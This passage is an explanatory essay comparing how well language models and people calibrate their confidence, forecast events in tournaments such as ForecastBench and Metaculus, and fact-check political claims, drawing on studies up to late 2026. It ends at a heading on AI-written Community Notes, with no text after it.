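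People's confidence fell more steeply than the models' as questions got harder. When Xu and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for an answer and its confidence, it got 95% of high-school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3 points. On expert chemistry questions, it got 35% right, with an ECE of 49 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence on the chemistry questions was still around 84%.

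The comparison with people is weak because the 2008 questions weren't available, so the models had to answer different ones. People may have adjusted their confidence better partly because the difficulty of their quizzes was more obvious. It is hard to judge the difficulty of expert chemistry questions by looking at them, and a layperson who saw only those might adjust poorly too.

Xu and colleagues also found that the models' confidence depends heavily on how they are asked about it. They showed the models ten questions at a time, asked how many they could answer correctly, and collected the answers separately. Across the nine combinations of subject and level, this cut GPT-4o's average ECE from about 23 points to 13. On a sample of 100 hard factual questions without answer options, GPT-4o's confidence dropped from 87% to 25%, while its accuracy was 31% with the old method and 36% with the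 new one. The new method therefore turned severe overconfidence into mild underconfidence.

All three models also gave higher confidence estimates when told to play an "expert" than when told to play a "layman", although their accuracy stayed about the same. A user who tells a chatbot that it is a leading cardiologist may therefore get more confident answers that are no more accurate.

### Experienced trivia players against models

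*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) puts people and models in the same contest. Each of its 243 questions is a series of clues to one answer, starting with obscure clues and getting easier. Teams compete to interrupt the clues with a buzzer. Buzzing too early risks a wrong answer, and waiting too long risks losing to the opponent, so the moment a team buzzes shows how confident it is.

Seventeen human teams played in 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o or the much smaller Mistral 7B. The models buzzed wrongly more often than people did, especially early in a question, when little information was available. Most human teams were less accurate than the best models for most of a question, but had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes. In a separate survey of 15 players, people were more than 50% likely to buzz when they had the right answer in mind, while the models stayed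 below 45%. One player said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it.

Sung and colleagues conclude that people are generally better calibrated than models, despite being less accurate. But the players were experienced competitors rather than average people, and they had practised judging when to buzz. The strongest teams did much better than the rest. The questions also put the models at a disadvantage. Their writers watched GPT-3.5's guesses and revised each question until the model failed on roughly all but the last clues, while aiming to keep the question answerable for people.

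Sung and colleagues also chose how confident a model had to be before it buzzed. They set this threshold using older questions that nobody had written to fool a machine. A threshold that works on ordinary questions will make a model buzz too readily on deceptive ones. The human players could adapt once they noticed that the clues were tricky, but the models' threshold stayed the same.

Even so, the result doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4 had a worse ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players in every subject, but GPT-4o's was slightly better than theirs in every subject. Sung and colleagues also devised a score for the models that takes account of how people did:

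calibration error = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

Here c is the model's confidence, g is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, h is roughly the share of human teams that have already answered correctly, and r rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A confident mistake counts most when few people know the answer, because they are then least able to catch it. This is a sensible way to weigh errors, but it ranks models without giving a human score to compare them with.

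### Paid volunteers against chatbots

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, come closest to a comparison with ordinary people. In five studies, they gave the same tasks to chatbots and to American volunteers recruited through the platform Prolific. The volunteers earned small bonuses for right answers and accurate estimates. The chatbots were free versions available between late 2023 and early 2025.

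In the first study, 502 people picked the winners of American football games over ten weeks and then estimated how many of their picks would be right. They got 60.6% right and expected 58.7%, so as a group they were slightly underconfident. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and expected 67.1%. Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, got 56.7% right and expected 65.7%.

People's individual estimates were no more accurate than the chatbots'. The typical person's estimate was 15.7 percentage points away from her actual result, while ChatGPT's was 9.4 points away and Bard's was 11.2. The difference between people and Bard could easily be chance. Much of each error is also luck, because with about 15 games a week, someone whose expectation was exactly right in the long run would still miss her weekly result by about 10 points on average. ChatGPT's error was therefore about as small as it could reasonably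 have been, though it made picks in only nine of the weeks.

Neither people nor chatbots could reliably tell their correct picks from their wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.52 for people, 0.55 for ChatGPT and 0.60 for Bard, where 0.5 is chance. These low scores may be due more to the difficulty of predicting football results than to the people or the chatbots.

In three later studies, Cash and colleagues asked for an estimate before the main task and another after it. The tasks were, in order, a game of recognising hand-drawn sketches, a trivia quiz on popular culture, and a quiz about an unnamed university, with answers that nobody could look up. Each quiz question had two options.

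| Task | Who answered | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | 110 people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
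| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | 110 people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini predicted that it would recognise ten of the 20 sketches. It recognised fewer than one on average, then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. ChatGPT did as well as people on the sketches, but it also raised its estimate afterwards, when it should have lowered it.

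Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers work, says the main finding is that people adjusted their expectations after a task and chatbots did not. The table supports a weaker claim. People lowered their estimates all three times. This helped on the sketches and probably on the university questions, where they had been overconfident. On the trivia quiz, their first estimate had been about right, and they lowered it to 9.7 out of 22, fewer than they could expect to get right by flipping a coin. Claude Haiku also moved its estimate in the right direction on both quizzes. Perhaps people simply feel humbled after a hard task, which improves their estimates only if they began too high.

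The group average also makes people look more accurate than they are. The average of their first estimates on the trivia quiz was off by less than half a question because overestimates and underestimates largely canceled out, but the typical individual was off by 3.5 questions.

Across all five studies, the chatbots' estimates of their totals were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as accurate in four and less accurate in seven. In discrimination, the chatbots did better in ten of 28 comparisons, about as well in 14 and worse in four. Claude models consistently estimated their totals more accurately than people did, while results for ChatGPT and Gemini varied by task. However, a hundred runs of one chatbot tend to repeat the same mistakes, so they aren't equivalent to a hundred different people. The counts also cover only a few chatbots, which are now out of date.

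### Where confidence comes from

Cash and colleagues also review research on metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. People can judge their chances of being right from three kinds of cue. The first is the task itself, since some words are harder to memorise than others. The second is the setting, such as whether a word came in the middle or at the end of a list. The third is the experience of answering, such as how quickly a name came to mind. People can use all three without looking directly into their own minds, and all three can mislead them.

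Language models can probably learn from their training text which kinds of questions are hard. Cash and colleagues doubt that the models have anything like the feeling of struggling for an answer, and suggest that the lack of it is why most of the chatbots didn't improve their estimates after a task. This is plausible, but their experiments measured only the estimates, not how the people or the chatbots arrived at them.

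Training also affects how well a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy. A language model first learns to predict text, and then learns, in further training, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after this second stage. The further training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points but also raised ECE by about 16. The study calculated ECE from the probabilities the models assigned to each answer option, not from confidence they stated in words.

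The same paper reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the conversation as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence. An ordinary user could try this by pasting an answer into a new chat and asking how likely it is to be right, but the experiment covered only small and medium-sized models from 2024 and 2025, and no people.

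### Models released in 2026

All the models in the comparisons with people so far date from 2025 or earlier. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, include some newer ones. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, precise calculations, exact words in well-known books, and things that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, on which lower is better. (The next section explains it in full.)

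Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best score among models, 0.103, which was close to the human score of 0.105. The human score came from one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in a single session with internet access and one minute for each, so it doesn't show how an average person would have done.

The volunteer's accuracy was only 70.5%, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with the volunteer's accuracy who stated 70.5% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.208, about twice as bad as the volunteer's actual score. The same calculation gives 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini's did. The format may partly explain this, since a person looking up a word in a book usually knows whether she found it before the minute ran out.

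Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst of the 15, and five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. So in 2026 models still varied too much, even within the same company, to say whether AI in general was overconfident.

Stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still contain useful information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 16 to 27 points, yet it helped predict when they would decline to answer. Replacing each level of stated confidence with the accuracy that usually went with it reduced the ECE to about 3 points or less. A developer could make the same correction before showing users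 a figure, but users can't make it themselves unless they have a record of how often a model's answers are right when it states 90% confidence.

Any such record may hold only for the language it came from. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (November 2026) tested seven models on school and college subjects in African languages and in English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error of the models' stated confidence was 56 points, compared with 43 for the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated.

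Most of the available results for the strongest models concern abstention, or how often a model declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. A more capable model can therefore state more falsehoods than its predecessor.

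The same tension appeared in June. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual questions, but 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was apparently more cautious about very obscure facts in 12 languages. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a second-hand summary of the model's system card, 55.2% of its answers were "unsure" and 12.1% were wrong.

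These figures have no human baseline, so they can't show whether an average person would have admitted ignorance more often. A simple experiment could test this. Researchers would give the same questions to a representative sample of adults and the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, record the confidence of each answer, and allow "I don't know" as a response. They would report ECE and discrimination separately, with results for easy and hard questions. None of the studies described here does all of this, and none includes claims that people were openly arguing about at the time.

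### Whether human calibration is a high enough bar

Sung and colleagues argue that models should be at least as well calibrated as people, because users expect this and are unprepared for confident mistakes that a person wouldn't make. This is a reasonable minimum, but how much meeting it justifies trust in a model depends on how well calibrated people are, which varies greatly with the task.

In Cash and colleagues' experiments, people's AUROC on a trivia quiz was 0.50, meaning that their confidence did not separate their right answers from their wrong ones. A chatbot could match them by stating random confidence levels. When people recognised sketches, their AUROC was 0.79. People can see whether a drawing looks like an owl, but most don't know how many baseball players hit exactly one home run last season. Whether a model is "as calibrated as people" therefore depends on how much those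 people know about the subject, much as it does when comparing accuracy.

An AI that matches people's ECE could also leave a user no better off. In the earlier example with 80 routine questions and 20 traps, the AI got 85 of the 100 right. If it stated 85% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, far better than most people's, but the user still couldn't tell which questions were traps. If it instead stated 98% on the routine questions and 33% on the traps, its ECE would again be zero, and the user would know which answers to replace with her own. Comparing ECE with people's would not distinguish these two systems.

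A better test is whether people can use a model's confidence to decide when to look elsewhere. To meet it, a developer would publish how often the model is right at each level of confidence, on both hard and easy questions, and then make the model act on the results. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if low confidence never changes its output.

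Users who don't have such figures can still ask a chatbot how sure it is. Trent Cash, whom Bittel interviewed, recommends this for important questions and considers low stated confidence a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. High confidence deserves less weight, since GPT-4o's stated confidence on logic puzzles averaged 86% even though it was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. People also find it harder to notice doubt in a chatbot than in a friend, who may frown or hesitate.

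## Forecasting tournaments with the public, skilled forecasters and AI

The tests described so far used questions with settled answers. Forecasting tournaments ask about events that haven't happened yet, which is as close as researchers can get to an answer key for questions people still dispute. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. He responded by asking people for probabilities and scoring their accuracy. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament with hundreds of geopolitical questions. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. People with a strong record on such questions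 are now called superforecasters.

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about next month's election, and no test-writer has removed the disagreement from it. Anyone can check the result afterwards, as with Goldman's example of the eclipse. Members of the public, superforecasters and models can all answer the same question at about the same time.

These advantages disappear if the event has already happened. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system, reported results on par with superforecasters', but the system had answered questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field by the forecasting website Metaculus, notes that about 1.65% of the system's search results may have leaked later information. The review treats such claims as inconclusive until a system repeats the result on questions whose outcomes aren't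 yet known.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers average the score over many questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Nadia gives the governing party an 80% chance of losing an election, while Omar says 60%. If the party loses, Nadia scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and Omar scores 0.16. If it wins, Nadia scores 0.64 and Omar 0.36. Nadia's bolder forecast therefore scores 0.12 better than Omar's if the party loses and 0.28 worse if it wins.

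The formula rewards people for stating what they believe. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 70% can expect to score 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Nadia and Omar can each expect a slightly worse 0.22, and someone who says 100% can expect 0.30.

The Brier score also rewards both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster who says 70% on 100 questions, 70 of which come true, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Suppose another says 90% on half of those questions and 50% on the rest, and the events happen at those rates. She is equally well calibrated, but her score is 0.17, which is lower and therefore better, because she can tell the likelier events from the others.

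A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with one another.

### How ForecastBench compares people and models

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) created *ForecastBench*, the main forecasting test that includes ordinary people. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of them work, still runs it. Some of its questions come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Software generates the others from public data. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

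For the first comparison, 500 people recruited through Prolific and Facebook each had an hour to answer 20 questions and explain their forecasts. That is three minutes per question. The 39 superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could start seeing and discussing one another's forecasts. Karger and colleagues scored the median forecast of each group on 200 questions. These were the results at launch:

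| Forecaster | Data questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given current data and market forecasts | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 17 models, roughly tied with the public overall. It did better than the public on the data questions and worse on the market questions, even when it was given the market's forecast. Many market questions were still open, so Karger and colleagues scored those forecasts by how close they came to the latest crowd forecast. The early scores therefore partly measured agreement with other people.

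The public's score reflects a crowd's judgment, since each question's median came from 49 people on average. Pooling forecasts improves accuracy even when nobody knows much. Suppose one person says 40% and another says 80%. If the event happens, they score 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while their pooled forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, their average is 0.40 and the pooled forecast scores 0.36. Either way, the pooled score is 0.04 lower, which is better. A model that ties with the public's median is therefore probably more accurate than the typical member of the public.

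By October 2025 models had clearly passed the crowd as well. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. GPT-4.5, the best model then on the leaderboard, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. (These scores adjust for the difficulty of the questions, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.)

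The test showed GPT-4.5 current market forecasts, and it mostly copied them. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and were identical on 26 of 122 questions. Part of its lead over the public was therefore the market's lead over the public. With only three minutes per question, the public was also rather easy to beat. Even so, the result is good evidence that a leading model of 2025, given the relevant figures, forecast better than an ordinary person who had only a few minutes.

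### Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before giving a final forecast. On market questions it ranked above the superforecaster median, which no AI system had done before. In March, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100.

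Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The 2026 AI systems and those superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so comparing them depends on a chain of statistical adjustments through other models. The institute acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment exaggerates in saying that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", because they could discuss the questions for about half of the nine days.

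The most important objection is that the AI systems may still be copying markets. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price that ForecastBench had supplied. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of statistical tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So if an active prediction market covers a question, a user can look up the price for free, and it will probably be at least as accurate as most AI systems' forecasts.

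### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by recruiting people for each new contest. Its tournaments pit bots, which use language models to forecast automatically, against ten professionals chosen for their records on the site. In the early 2026 tournament, described in *FutureEval spring results*, both sides answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could talk to one another. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using other questions, so a bot couldn't be selected because of lucky forecasts on these 99.

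For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column of this table translates each season's average into an example:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | If professionals gave the outcome 50%, bots gave it |
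|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row follows from the gap and the p-value. The bots made most of their progress between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the change from spring to summer is too small to be statistically significant.

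A p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction 93.5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. The summer data fit the teams being equally good very well, but they also fit either team leading by 5 points.

To show equality, researchers would first have to decide what difference is too small to matter. If they chose 3 points, the whole interval would have to lie between −3 and 3. Neither 2026 season meets that standard. Without such a standard, a difference that isn't statistically significant can be mistaken for equality. In the last quarter of 2024, the bots trailed by 8.9 points, which wasn't significant, but they lost the next two contests by about twice as much, and both losses were significant.

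The same caution applies to ForecastBench. The institute's p-values are one-sided and test only for a gap in the superforecasters' favour. The p-value is 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Both results count as "indistinguishable", but Google DeepMind's is weaker support for equality.

Team scores also don't show differences between individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest, compared with nine of the ten in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best bots. Pooling bots can also help less than expected because many of them make the same mistakes.

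No ordinary people took part in these contests. The Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, gives some idea of how a bot compares with interested amateurs. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd among 1,130 people in spring 2026, which suggests that it beat 97% of them. But it also placed 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which suggests that it beat about 40% of that group. The second ranking is more informative because people who answer only a few questions can't collect many points.

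More specialised bots did better over the summer. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the next Cup, including first. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. He compares the Cup to an exhibition match because it isn't a strict test of one side against the other.

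### Forecasts about AI progress

Superforecasters are usually the strongest human group in these comparisons, but not on every subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

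Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but models reached 94% by September.

The experts' forecasts were better by comparison, but they could still be far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

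These forecasts are less useful for ranking groups than a hundred unrelated questions would be, because most of the forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. Anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on nearly all of them, including company leaders, who have a financial reason to sound optimistic. If progress had stalled, the same people might have come last.

Skill at forecasting AI doesn't necessarily carry over to other subjects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 set of predictions. The technical predictions mostly held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Anyone deciding whose forecast to believe therefore needs to know each forecaster's track record on similar questions.

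AI forecasting systems seem to share the superforecasters' weakness on this subject. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a series of misses in the same direction.

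### From forecasting systems to everyday questions

The AI systems with the best results differ from the chatbots most people use. Alexander tried one from the company FutureSearch, asking whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It split the work among several copies of a model, cited 212 sources and estimated a 7% chance after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know before 2040.

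In November 2026 Alexander put ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. Metaculus estimated in its review that good forecasting software improves results about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. In the spring tournament the best bot with Metaculus's standard instructions finished 18th of 173, and even that bot could search the news. In a test on open questions, AIA Forecaster's Brier score, where higher is worse, was 3.6 times as high without search. A chatbot that answers from memory may therefore forecast much worse than a leaderboard suggests, and the user may not notice whether it has searched.

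Tournament questions also have to be more precise than the questions people argue about. "Will a phone ban work in our schools?" might become "Will the district's average mathematics score rise by at least 3% by June 2027?" Two parents could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether such a rise would mean the ban had worked.

Many policy arguments concern what would happen if someone took a certain action, which forecasters call a conditional question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether they were better or worse than an average smart person.

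Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether one event would cause another, which is what people care about. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. The opposition might win because the economy is already failing, in which case its victory wouldn't be the cause of the recession. To study causal forecasts, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs.

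If two people disagree about whether the last rise in the minimum wage reduced employment, they will never be able to observe what employment would have been without it. They can forecast next year's employment figures, and an AI system may do that better than either of them, but they could still explain the result differently.

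## Fact-checking and political claims

Unlike forecasts, which can eventually be checked against what happened, most political claims that people argue about online can be judged only if someone investigates them. Researchers who test laypeople or AI models on such claims usually treat professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the right answers. Laypeople do surprisingly well by this standard, as long as researchers pool their judgments.

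### Small crowds against professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports a February 2020 study that compared 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk with three professional fact-checkers. The study used 207 news articles selected by Facebook's software, which favoured articles that were about politics or health, looked likely to be false, or had spread widely. The professionals researched each article for up to half an hour, while the laypeople read only the headline and opening lines and took about 36 seconds per article.

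The professionals often disagreed. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and this fell to 0.56 for the 109 political articles. They also labelled each article true, misleading, false or "can't tell", and all three chose the same label for only 49.3% of articles.

Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans:

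| Group | Correlation with the professionals' average rating |
|---|---|
| 8 people who could see the publisher's name | 0.58 |
| 12 people who couldn't | 0.57 |
| 22 people who could | 0.66 |

The first two figures are not significantly different from the 0.62 among professionals, and the third is significantly higher.

This comparison flatters the crowd a little. The 0.62 compares one professional with another, while the crowd's figures compare it with the average of all three, which is less noisy. If a fourth professional agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, the correlation between her ratings and their average would be

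0.62 ÷ √((1 + 2 × 0.62) ÷ 3) ≈ 0.72

By that standard, 22 laypeople do almost as well as one professional, which is still impressive for people who had done no research. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that later experiments have also found that fairly small groups of non-experts can be about as accurate as experts.

Individuals did much worse, and Allen and colleagues warn that they often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. One person's ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with the professionals' average, an estimate based on the figures for 8 and 22 people that assumes all of them were about equally good. An AI system that reached 0.5 would therefore beat the typical individual but still do worse than the combined ratings of eight people who had looked briefly at the headline. An individual user can't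 easily gather a balanced crowd, but a social media company can, for about $0.90 per article with ten raters.

Democrats agreed with the professionals more than Republicans did. Agreement was also higher among people who knew more about politics or did better on a test of reflective thinking. But a crowd of 26 drawn only from one of the groups that agreed more was not significantly better than a mixed crowd of the same size. Shown one true article and one that wasn't, the crowd rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time if the professionals had been unanimous, but only 74% to 78% of the time if they had disagreed.

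### AI crowds against human crowds

*Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Costabile, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of AI agents with a human crowd on 70 political statements from 2022. The researchers told each agent to play a person with a certain age, education and political outlook. The human answers came from an earlier experiment with 200 people. Ten people and ten agents judged each statement, and expert fact-checkers supplied the answer key.

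| Crowd | Right about true or false, out of 70 | Exact label on a six-point scale, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 33 |
| People | 62 | 33 |

Costabile and colleagues conclude that agents outperform human crowds. But when the task was to judge statements as true or false, only Llama was more than one statement ahead, and its lead of five is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even in the most favourable case, where Llama got everything right that the people did, plus five more, two equally good crowds would produce a five to nil split in one direction or the other about 6% of the time.

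These were small models from 2023 and 2024, much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. But they had help from GPT-4o, a larger model, which had summarised the web pages they used as evidence and had access to the statement each summary was for.

The two kinds of crowd had similar scores, but the Llama agents agreed with one another far more than the people did. Their agreement was 0.88, compared with 0.15 for the people, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten copies of Llama gave nearly the same answer whatever person they were playing, so one copy would probably have done almost as well as ten. The people's pooled answer was right on 62 statements despite their disagreement.

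### Grok and Perplexity on X

On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, for fact-checks between February and September 2025. Most of the requests concerned politics, economics and current events.

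The researchers compared the chatbots' verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly instead of through X did better and were not significantly behind the fact-checkers.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives newer figures from a September 2026 revision of the same study, which used 188 posts and three hired professionals. Grok-3, a model from 2025, agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but more than half of that change came from lower agreement among the humans. Neither comparison includes laypeople, so they show that Grok was close to a professional but not how far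 ahead it was of the person asking.

*@Grok Is This True?* reports that the two chatbots gave matching ratings to 52.6% of the posts both rated, and opposite ratings, one true and the other false, to 13.6%. These disagreements matter because people revise their beliefs after reading the chatbots' fact-checks about as much as they do after reading professional ones.

Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties were more likely to ask for checks of posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

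To study what people doubt, Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that received a clear verdict, Grok rated 51.4% true. The share varied little by topic, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science, climate and the environment. These are Grok's own verdicts, so they don't measure its accuracy. As a partial check, Wack and Warren put some of the same claims to Perplexity, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This is higher agreement than in the earlier study, but the check left out claims that Perplexity couldn't resolve.

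Only 30.4% of Grok's answers linked to a source or named one. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or "searches", and the rest gave no evidence. Most users therefore had to check the claim from scratch, defer to Grok, or ignore its verdict.

### Community Notes written by AI

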